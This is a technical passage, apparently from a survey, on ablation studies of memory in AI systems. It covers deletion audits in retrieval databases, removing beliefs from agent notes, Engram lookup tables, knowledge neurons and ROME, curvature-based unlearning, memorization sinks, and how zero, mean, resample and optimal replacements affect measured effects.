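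where the symbol **1** stands for one if the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise. L is parametric leakage, a correct answer that the model can give from its own parameters. R is retrieval-mediated correctness, a correct answer after deletion that the model gives only when it can consult the remaining entries. The ablation effect is still the difference between FULL and DEL-ON. The third state helps to explain what the deletion failed to remove.

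Raeesi and Roed used the database released with the model and built twelve small ones about countries, politicians and sports. For each subject they made four versions:

- Base contains each fact once, in its standard form.
- Alias contains the facts only under alternative names.
- Noise adds entries that lead to the same answer by another route.
- Collision adds entries about the same subject with a different answer.

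The capital of the United States shows how these designs matter:

| State | Entry available for retrieval | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | United States – Capital – Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. |
| DEL-ON, Noise | Government of United States – Seat of Government – Washington, D.C. | Washington, D.C. |
| DEL-ON, Collision | United States – Largest City – New York City | New York City |
| DEL-OFF | None | Almost always wrong |

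The first row shows a successful lookup. The last row shows the usual result for the country databases, where the model answered correctly without retrieval only 3 times in 3,720. If it also fails without retrieval in this case, L = 0. In the Noise database, R = 1 because the surviving entry supplies the answer. In the Collision database, R = 0 and the model gives the wrong city.

The entry about the seat of government survives because alias deletion removes an entry only if its subject, relation and object all match. The object is the same, but the list of aliases does not include "Government of United States" as another name for the country. The procedure therefore treats the two entries as different facts, although they would mean much the same thing to a person who wanted the capital forgotten.

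The full audit covered 12,228 deletions, from 2,038 facts in the databases, each asked about in six ways. Leakage was 0.11 per cent, or 14 correct answers. L and R together ranged from 0.7 per cent for the released database to 13.6 per cent for Noise. Raeesi and Roed conclude that the model's parameters hold very little of the deleted knowledge, and that what survives depends mainly on the database.

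### How far the audit supports this conclusion

These percentages count every deleted fact, including those the model could not answer to begin with. With the databases intact, it gave exactly the right answer only about 33 to 46 per cent of the time. Deleting a fact that the model never managed to retrieve can't show whether the deletion worked. A more informative figure compares the correct answers that remain with those the model gave before:

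| Database design | Correct when intact | L + R after deletion | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | about 46% | 0.7% | about 2% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% | about 11% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% | about 16% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% | about 19% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% | about 41% |

The last column is approximate, since the model may get a few facts right after deletion that it got wrong before. But it changes the impression considerably, because it shows that around two fifths of the accuracy in the Noise databases survived deletion.

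Scores varied widely across the databases behind this average. On three of the twelve custom databases, the model scored between zero and about 1 per cent before anything was deleted. These three account for 2,880 of the 12,228 deletions, almost a quarter. One is the Noise database about politicians, although the Base version on the same subject worked fairly well. Adding more entries shouldn't reduce every score to almost nothing, so something probably went wrong with retrieval or scoring.

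The Noise figure of 13.6 per cent includes these failures. For countries alone, the model still answered about 35 per cent of questions correctly after deletion. The average score for word overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.58 to 0.36. Relying on alias deletion in a database like this would leave much of the information accessible.

After 100 facts were deleted from the released database, the model was asked about each in six ways and gave 4 correct answers out of 600. This is encouraging, but the figure may be low because few of the sampled facts have close paraphrases elsewhere in the full database, which has 54.6 million entries.

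The model's low accuracy with the databases intact matters less for the claim about leakage. It answered roughly 4,500 of the 12,228 questions correctly, and dividing the 14 leaks by that number still gives a rate of only about 0.3 per cent.

Another problem is that DEL-OFF disables retrieval, so deleting facts from the database should not change the model's answers. L therefore measures how well this model can answer without its database, not the effect of deletion. The model might also hold some information that it does not express when a lookup returns nothing. A near-zero L is good evidence that the model seldom gives the facts unaided, but weaker evidence that they are absent from its parameters.

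Raeesi and Roed also report a retrieval artifact rate. An artifact is a correct answer in DEL-ON when none of the retrieved entries is equivalent to the deleted fact. Let G(f) be one if such an equivalent entry appears and zero if it does not. Then

$$A(f) = \mathbf{1}[Y(f,\text{DEL-ON}) = o]\,(1-G(f))$$

The measured rates of A and R are almost identical for every type of database and every way of asking. This looks like strong evidence that similar entries supply the surviving answers, but the two quantities have to agree under the conditions of the audit:

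1. If the deletion is complete, no equivalent entry remains, so G(f) = 0 and A(f) is one whenever the DEL-ON answer is correct.
2. If the model can't answer without retrieval, L(f) = 0, so R(f) is also one whenever the DEL-ON answer is correct.
3. Therefore A(f) = R(f).

Raeesi and Roed prove this in Proposition 6.1 and interpret the agreement as confirmation that their deletion procedure was complete. The agreement can't also be independent evidence about where the answers came from.

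The comparisons between states and between databases provide better evidence. Disabling retrieval removes nearly all the correct answers that survive deletion, so those answers must depend on something the model retrieves. Adding alternative routes to the answer also leaves more correct answers after deletion, at least for countries. These results make the explanation by similar entries plausible, although the match between A and R adds no support for it.

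It may also apply to the Base databases, where no one had added an alternative route, because retrieval still returns the closest remaining entry. If someone deletes the entry for one country's currency, for example, retrieval might return the entry for a neighbouring country that uses the same currency.

Raeesi and Roed propose deleting all entries within a certain similarity of the original, which should catch more paraphrases. But this might also delete a different fact, such as the entry about New York as the largest city, making it harder to attribute a loss to the original item.

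### When removing an item improves performance

Agent 7, one of the island agents, was among the weakest tower builders in its group even though it knew how to make extra blocks with the rock. Its notes contained the false belief that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller columns.

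Agent 12 had a similar problem. It recorded as "verified" that jumping raised it by only about two centimetres, and later advised itself not to waste time trying to climb. It never got onto a raised platform in its thirty hours or the later tests, although other agents regularly climbed platforms by jumping. The researchers did not report deleting this belief, so its effect is less certain than in Agent 7's case.

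Beliefs like these can persist because they discourage the behaviour that would disprove them. An agent that never tries to climb won't find out that it can. Another agent had written down as a fact that the rock could not be placed, but it corrected this mistake without anyone editing its memory. It tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and then used the rock as a step to reach the Spire.

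A false item can also be worse than no information. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives language models problems such as adding the cost of seven notebooks at \$4 each and nine pens at \$2 each, where the correct total is \$46. A false statement that the pens cost \$27 in total leads the model to answer \$55. In a new session, the model receives only a short memory note and a message that the subtotal for the pens is wrong.

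Kwon compares a lossy note, which keeps the wrong total but leaves out the prices and quantities, with an empty note, which contains none of this information. Neither gives the model enough to calculate the correct answer. With the empty note, the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Grok 4.3 declined to answer in all 96 trials. With the lossy note, Llama gave wrong totals in 17 per cent of trials and Grok in 57 per cent.

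Replacing the lossy note with the empty one ablates the wrong total, but whether the total appears harmful depends on how answers are scored. If the tester counts only correct answers, both scores are zero, so the ablation effect is zero and the harm is missed. If each wrong answer loses a point and declining loses nothing, Grok's average score is −0.57 with the total and 0 without it, which gives an ablation effect of −0.57.

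Four of the eight models that Kwon tested gave more wrong answers with the lossy note than with the empty one. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either note. When a required field forced these four to enter a number, they entered the old wrong total in 72 to 100 per cent of trials with the lossy note. They never entered that total with the empty note, though they could still enter another wrong number. The note's effect therefore depended partly on whether the model could decline to answer.

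The size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain. Kwon planted most of the errors and reports a milder effect when the small model had made the mistake itself. The empty note also gave the models nothing to calculate from, so it isn't surprising that they declined.

A third note shows that deletion can improve ordinary accuracy too. When the note contained the prices and quantities along with a wrong total, the small model gave the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, and when the wrong total was deleted, it did so every time. Stronger models were correct in both cases, so the effect of the stale total depended on the model reading it.

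A negative ablation effect does not show that an item is false. Agent 1's note about throwing during a jump was accurate, but it lowered one of the agent's scores. A false item can also have no measurable effect. One agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no aerodynamics. Deleting such a belief would change a score only if the agent used it to decide what to throw.

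## Removing learned lookup tables and facts stored in weights

Researchers can also remove parts of a learned lookup table or of a network's ordinary weights. It is harder to tell what such a part contained, or where one item ends and the next begins, than with a note or a database row.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Engram, a lookup table inside a language model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary models spend several layers of computation recognising familiar phrases. In one model, it took six layers for the token "Wales" at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" to stand for the person rather than the country. Engram instead fetches a stored list of numbers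 for the last two or three tokens.

There are far too many possible phrases to give each one its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash, a fixed arithmetic rule that turns any sequence of tokens into a row number. A toy rule for three tokens is to multiply their numbers in the vocabulary by 3, 5 and 7, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by the number of rows:

| Phrase | Token numbers | Sum | Row in a table of 11 | Row in a table of 13 |
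|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess of Wales | 17, 4, 52 | 435 | 6 | 6 |
| by the way | 8, 2, 7 | 83 | 6 | 5 |

The phrases collide in the first table, where they share row 6, but not in the second. Engram uses the same idea with eight hashes for two-token sequences and eight for three-token sequences. It joins the sixteen rows into one entry, e, so two phrases of the same length would be indistinguishable only if they collided in all eight tables for that length.

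From e the network computes a key k and a value v. It compares the key with h, its current internal signal, which also reflects the earlier text:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h \cdot \bar k}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, v$$

The bars mark lists rescaled to a standard size, d is their length, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 2 gives α = 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The gate α lets most of the value through when the entry fits the context and little when it doesn't, for example after a collision. The tokens alone determine the rows, so an experimenter can list every row a text will use before running the model on it.

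### Switching off the whole table

Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table's output in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It kept 81 to 93 per cent on tests of reading comprehension, which supply a passage containing the answer.

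Percentages of the original score retained are not quite comparable across tests, because guessing helps more on some than on others. A model that had scored 60 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test would keep about 42 per cent of that score by guessing, whereas guessing would get almost no answers right on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer. But 81 per cent is far above what guessing would achieve, so the difference between the two groups is real.

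Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge. However, they also trained a model of the same size without Engram, and it scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 50.7 for the model with Engram. Other weights can evidently hold most of this knowledge when there is no table. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the model never ran without its table during training, which may distort the results on tasks that combine several abilities. They therefore concentrated on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, the two extremes.

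Some of the factual loss may also come from failing to recognise names. Signals in the fifth layer of the model with Engram resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the model without it, which suggests that the Engram model's early layers rely on the table to identify phrases. With the table removed, the model might answer a question about Diana incorrectly because it no longer recognises her name, even if its other weights store the answer. In a reading test, it could still match the name in the question to the same name in the passage.

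The test removes a whole module, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing any single entry. A single entry could be removed, but less cleanly than a database row, because the hash maps many token pairs to the same entry. DeepSeek has since built Engram into a released model, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives Engram's size as 196 billion parameters, in tables of about 16 million rows each. If the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple", as in the earlier model, there are 10 billion possible pairs, or about 600 for each row. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, but deleting a row would still affect more than one phrase.

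A cleaner ablation would leave the rows unchanged and return zeros only when one exact phrase occurs. Even this would remove a phrase rather than a fact. The entry for "Princess of Wales" is used in every sentence that contains those words, whatever the sentence is about, and the separate entry for "of Wales" would remain.

### When the lookup gets in the way

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added lookup memory of this type to two open language models and tested them on biology and chemistry. The biology tasks included answering questions about laboratory protocols and putting the steps of a protocol in order. Some of the scores went up and others went down:

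| Model and task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, protocol questions | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordering steps | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, protocol questions | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned, ordering steps | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned, protocol questions | 0.60 | 0.39 |

The first three rows use the original models, and the last two use versions with some additional training. Scores on protocol questions varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, so the fall from 0.60 to 0.39 is not due to chance. The original Qwen3-8B scored the same on these questions with and without the memory, so the harm came from combining the memory with fine-tuning.

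Bi and colleagues then built a router that uses the question to set whether the memory acts, in which layers and how strongly. With the router, the score on protocol questions was 0.61. They tuned it separately for each task and model, so some improvement was likely, but a recovery this large suggests that the memory helps with some questions and hurts with others. Switching off the whole table measures only the average of these effects.

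### Why an ordinary weight matrix has no entries

Most of what a language model knows is in ordinary weights, which form large matrices, or grids of numbers. A small example shows how a matrix can store several items without having a place for any of them. Suppose four input units connect to two output units, and we want each of three keys to produce its own value:

| Pattern | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
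| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 0) |
| B | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 4) |
| C | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (4, 4) |

An outer product is the grid obtained by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another. Adding the outer products of the values and keys, and dividing by 4 to keep the size right, gives the weight matrix:

$$W=\tfrac14\left(v_A k_A^{\top}+v_B k_B^{\top}+v_C k_C^{\top}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

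We look up a pattern by multiplying W by its key. For key A, the first row gives 2 + 2 = 4 and the second gives 2 − 2 = 0, which is the right value. The lookup is exact because the three keys are perpendicular, meaning that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero.

There are now two ways to remove something. We can subtract the term for pattern C, or we can delete the first input unit by setting the first column of W to zero:

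| Query | Intact matrix | C's term subtracted | Input unit 1 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Key B | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) |
| Key C | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

Subtracting C's term removes only C, but deleting the unit damages all three patterns. Deleting the third input unit would change nothing, because its column contains only zeros. All three patterns contribute to that column, but their contributions happen to cancel.

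The subtraction worked because we knew the key and value of pattern C. Someone who had only the eight numbers in W could not recover them, because other patterns produce the same matrix. For example, W also results from storing (2, 2) under the key (1, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0) under (0, 1, 0, 0), and (0, −2) under (0, 0, 0, 1). In a larger memory, the keys also usually overlap, since four input units allow at most four perpendicular keys. The key for C would then still return a mixture of the values stored under similar keys after the subtraction.

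The simplest form of training also changes a weight matrix by adding outer products, one for each token processed. But there can be trillions of these, and each depends on the state of the whole network when it is added. Nobody records them, and most don't correspond to a fact.

### Feed-forward layers and knowledge neurons

In a transformer, the usual design for language models, attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices with a row of neurons between them. If x is the incoming signal, its output is

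$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where kᵢ lists the weights into neuron i, vᵢ lists the weights out of it, and f determines how strongly the neuron responds. This is similar to a lookup in a learned key-value table, except that the scores don't have to sum to one.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace how this resemblance led to a theory of where models store facts. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. They found neurons that responded to patterns a person could describe, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues claimed that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on a few "knowledge neurons", typically in the topmost layers.

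To find these neurons, Dai's group raised each neuron's activity in small steps from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact. Setting those neurons to zero made the correct answer less probable and left other answers largely unchanged.

The small number of neurons is limited evidence that this removes a single memory item. When Niu and colleagues applied the method, they started with neurons that scored highly on at least 70 per cent of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold until two to five neurons remained. This search would report only a few neurons even if many others contributed a little.

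The same search also found neurons linked to grammar in BERT, an older language model, including one for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing them shifted the probabilities but rarely changed which word the model chose. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which should not count as knowledge, and that the theory of knowledge neurons is an oversimplification at best.

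Another test was whether changing a fact has the right consequences. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, a method that edits a fact by adding a single outer product to a feed-forward matrix in the middle of the network. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. An edit about treating toothache should also carry over to questions about tooth pain. ROME failed both tests. In an earlier evaluation, editing methods succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on reworded questions, but only about 50 per cent when the answer had to follow from the edited fact. For example, changing where someone studied should also change the city they studied in.

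These failures show that editing an association doesn't update everything a person would infer from it. They are weaker evidence against the idea of a key-value memory, which we would expect to work in only one direction. If a database stores capitals by country, changing Canada's capital to Rome doesn't create an entry for Rome.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited layer held the fact, because later layers can override an answer that earlier layers produced. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found discrepancies between where a method called causal tracing located facts and how well ROME's edits worked.

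More recent papers mostly keep the idea that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, but drop the claim that a fact is stored in a few neurons. Cheng and colleagues still describe the key-value idea as a widely held hypothesis and cite knowledge neurons as evidence. But studies of text that models can recite word for word describe that kind of memory as spread across the network, and some have found better targets for removal than neurons.

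### Removing directions that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, used the curvature of the loss to look for directions in a model's weights that serve memorisation. A direction is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions, like adding or subtracting a pattern's term in the small matrix. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and its curvature describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction.

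Small changes to a model's weights can disrupt its recall of a passage it has memorised exactly, so its loss on that passage is sharply curved in some directions. But these directions differ from one passage to the next. Suppose that among 1,000 texts, one direction has a curvature of 500 for a single memorised passage and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.5, lower than that of a direction that helps with all the texts and has a curvature of 2 for each. Low average curvature over a large collection of text can therefore indicate memorisation, even though high curvature indicates it for a single passage.

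To estimate the average curvature, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. They recorded the signals entering each feed-forward matrix and the gradients at its output, which indicate how changes there would affect the loss. From these they computed main output directions uᵢ with strengths λᵢ, and main input directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ. They could then rewrite the matrix as a sum of outer products:

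$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The estimated curvature of each term is λᵢμⱼ. The researchers kept the terms with the highest estimated curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and set the others to zero. In the main experiment, they edited three layers of a model with 7 billion parameters and used known memorised passages to choose the layers.

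The recitation test checked whether the model, given the beginning of a memorised passage, continued it word for word. BalancedSubnet, one of the methods compared below, trains on the passages to be forgotten. The simpler method ignores curvature and drops the directions that contribute least to the matrix itself. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about ordinary text, so lower is better.

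| What they removed | Recited training passages | Recited historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weights chosen by BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Least important directions of the matrix | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The quotations were a harder test because neither the curvature method nor BalancedSubnet had used them. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, which suggests that it had mainly learned to block the passages it trained on. In the larger model, the simpler method did almost as well as the curvature method. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7 per cent of the quotations after that method was applied, compared with 39.6 per cent after the simpler one. All three methods made the larger model noticeably worse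 at predicting ordinary text.

The loss of other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

Like the model without its Engram table, the edited model could still use facts in a supplied text but was worse at producing them from memory. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent for the chief executives of companies but changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country and its largest city. This fits the curvature explanation, since a direction used for a rare fact affects few texts.

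In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions in the same benchmark hardly changed.

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, which explains the work for a wider audience, suggests that arithmetic and the recitation of memorised passages use some of the same parts of the model. The ablation doesn't quite establish this, because it removes a very large number of directions at once, and arithmetic could depend on some of them and recitation on others. Removing smaller groups separately would show whether one ability can be impaired without the other. Merullo and colleagues also leave open whether the model has memorised sums or calculates them with narrow, precise mechanisms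 that few other tasks need.

An image classifier was a clearer case because the researchers knew what it had memorised. They had given random labels to a tenth of the training images, and a model can learn such labels only by memorising them. Removing low-curvature directions reduced the share of these images given the memorised label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. The share given the correct label rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent, even though the model had never seen the correct labels for those images. Evidently, the model had kept its ability to recognise the objects, but the memorised labels had masked it.

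### Zeroing the parameters that learned a passage

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used training history to choose which parameters to remove. They worked with Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved during training. For a memorised passage, they estimated how much each parameter had helped to reduce the loss when the model trained on that passage, then set the parameters with the largest contributions to zero.

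The sample contained 64 memorised passages for each model. A passage counted as memorised if the model produced its second 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. In a model with 1 billion parameters, zeroing a tiny fraction of the parameters stopped nearly all of this recitation. The loss on ordinary text rose by less than 0.1 unless the researchers removed many more. Replacing the parameters with an average value worked about as well, so the result doesn't depend on setting them to zero.

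Exact recitation is easy to disrupt, though, because one wrong token out of 32 counts as a complete failure. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce exact recitation for 10 to 20 per cent of the passages in an existing list, even before removing anything, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Merullo and colleagues used a stricter test of removal, which counted a passage as still recited if three quarters of it matched. By this measure their edited model recited 8.8 per cent of the training passages and 23.8 per cent of the quotations, compared with 3.4 and 16.1 per cent for exact matches.

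The parameters that change most in training are also not always the ones needed for recitation. The highest scores were in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start. Zeroing parameters there worsened both recitation and ordinary prediction, so the researchers excluded the embeddings. Most of the parameters they then removed were in attention layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, stopped the recitation.

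This is hard to reconcile with the view that feed-forward layers alone hold the memorised text. The attention head may store some of the text, or it may only help to recognise the opening words or copy information from them, in which case disabling it would block access to passages stored elsewhere. Eichin and colleagues describe memorisation as spread across the model, with peaks in the lower layers.

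### Training a memory that can be removed

Removing a memory after training may damage other abilities that depend on the same weights. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, studied this in small models trained on children's stories. They repeated 100 stories 128 times each, and in another version they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. One removal method they tried used the same kind of gradient calculation as the search for knowledge neurons. It removed the random strings with little harm to the model but had difficulty removing the ordinary stories.

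They attribute the difference to how much the network can reuse. A random string has little in common with normal text, while a story uses vocabulary and grammar that the network needs anyway. They also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that ordinary training does not reach the solution that stores a natural passage separately from general features.

One apparent remedy is to divide the neurons into memory neurons and general neurons before training, so that repeated texts change only the first group and all other texts change only the second. Ghosal and colleagues found that this made the model worse, because the general neurons could no longer learn from the repeated texts. Removing the memory neurons also harmed the model, and the harm grew as training went on, because the general neurons had trained with the memory neurons active and had come to rely on their output.

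Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the main small-scale experiment, 70 per cent of the feed-forward neurons were active for every story, and the remaining 30 per cent were sinks. Each story had an identification number that switched on the same sinks, about three tenths of them, every time the model saw that story.

The shared neurons are trained on every text, so they accumulate what the texts have in common. They also pick up details of single stories, but training on other texts tends to overwrite these. Fewer texts interfere in the sinks, so the details last there until the story is repeated. The shared neurons are also trained with different sets of sinks, so they depend less on any one of them.

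After training, the researchers switched off all the sinks. The small model then predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories, which is close to zero in a normal model, rose to about 66 per cent of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories. So some memorisation remained in the shared neurons.

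The method needs reliable information about which training texts are repeats. It still worked when 10 per cent of the repetitions had the wrong identification number, but it isolated the memorised text much less well when half did. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether someone trying to extract the stories could still recover them.

Sinks are closer to a removable memory than an ordinary model's weights are, but they are still not separate memory items. There are far fewer sink neurons than texts, and each neuron is active for about 30 of the 100 repeated stories. Switching off one story's sinks would therefore affect many of the other stories, much as deleting an Engram row affects every phrase that shares it.

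## What replaces the removed item, and what the result is compared with

After researchers switch off a group of sink neurons or a lookup table, the later layers still receive numbers from the place where the removed part used to write, and they process a zero like any other value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how to read and edit transformers directly, points out that a transformer has no special value for "nothing here". An ablation therefore always replaces what it removes with something, and the measured effect depends on the replacement and on the system used for comparison.

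### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's normal output for input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's final output when an experimenter puts a in place of A(x). If X and X′ are two inputs drawn independently from the same task, the four usual replacements are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & a = 0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]\\
\text{resample:}\quad & a = A(X')\\
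\text{optimal:}\quad & a = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(M(X,c),\,M(X))\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over inputs, M(X) is the intact network's output, and L measures how far the two outputs differ. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on some other input. The last method, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), searches for the single constant that changes the network's outputs least on average.

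For example, suppose a component outputs −2 for half of the inputs and 4 for the other half, and the rest of the network drops the sign, so that the final output is |a|. The intact network then gives 2 and 4. If L is the squared difference from these outputs, the four ablations give:

| Replacement | Value of a | Final output | Loss on each kind of input | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4 and 16 | 10 |
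| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 and 9 | 5 |
| Resample | −2 or 4 | 2 or 4 | 2 and 2, on average | 2 |
| Optimal | 3 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

All four replacements remove the same information, because none depends on the current input, but the measured loss varies tenfold. The mean, 1, does badly because the component never outputs that value, and the rest of the network turns it into an answer that is too low for every input.

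The ranking of the methods can also change. If the rest of the network passed *a* on unchanged, the loss would be 10 for zero, 9 for the mean and 18 for resampling. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best possible constant for squared error whenever the rest of the network is linear in the component's output, as in this case, but most networks are far from linear.

Zero and mean ablation also remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation removes both. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) treats zero ablation as cutting the component out and mean ablation as leaving a constant in its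 place, because each component in a transformer adds its output to a running signal. Zero ablation can therefore overstate what an item's specific content contributes, since it also removes the average part.

How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares setting the activations of units involved in grammar to zero with setting them to their average. In five kinds of model, the average activations were almost zero, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

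### Deleting information and feeding in a misleading signal

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can lower performance. Deletion removes information about the current input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with its other signals in a way that never occurred in training.

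In their example, a classifier has to tell apart two equally likely inputs and relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, and the resulting loss of about 0.69 measures how much the information helped. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite and no longer measures how much the information helped.

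Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as a constant can. The argument is short:

1. A replacement that does not depend on the current input is either a constant or a random choice among constants.
2. The average loss from a random choice is the average of the losses from those constants.
3. An average can't be lower than the lowest loss any constant achieves, which is the loss from optimal ablation.

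The optimal constant contains no more information about the input than another method's replacement value, so any additional loss from that method must come from the particular value it inserts.

To measure the difference, Li and Janson ablated each attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, an older language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". Li and Janson also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This disturbs little besides the names, so it is a useful standard, but it needs a suitable matching sentence for every input.

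| Replacement | Average loss | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the effect of zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The rank correlations suggest that zero ablation also puts the components in a rather different order of importance.

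The choice of replacement also affects where a fact seems to be stored. Causal tracing hides the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores one part of the network at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. In Li and Janson's tests on a larger GPT-2 model, a fact looked more spread out across the attention layers when the subject was hidden with random noise than when it was replaced with an optimal constant. With noise, restoring five neighbouring layers recovered at most 20.2 per cent. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent, while the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent.

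Li and Janson acknowledge that in optimal ablation, every available constant may give the rest of the network somewhat misleading information, and that the best constant may activate a route the network did not normally use. A constant fitted to a task can also carry general information about the task. The test therefore needs varied answers, because if nearly every answer is "1 pm", a constant that always produces "1 pm" will make the ablated component look unimportant.

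The replacement matters especially when an experimenter removes many components at once. *Through the Looking Glass* tests circuits, small groups of components that supposedly produce a prediction, by keeping the circuit and replacing everything else. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3 per cent when they were resampled values. Zeros did better partly because they also removed components that had been suppressing the prediction, so the higher figure is not good evidence that the circuit can produce the prediction by itself.

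### The same choice in a text store

With written notes, the experimenter has to decide what the model reads instead of the deleted note. Suppose the assistant at the medical practice retrieves the best-matching note for each question, and its store also contains a note that the practice closes at 6 pm on weekdays. After deleting the note about Wednesdays, the tester could do one of three things:

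- **Leave a gap.** The assistant receives no note and may answer that it doesn't know the closing time.
- **Let the next-ranked note fill the gap.** The assistant reads about the weekday hours and may wrongly tell a patient to come at 4 pm on Wednesday.
- **Insert unrelated text of equal length.** The assistant reads about invoices, for example, so its input is as long as before but does not help with the question.

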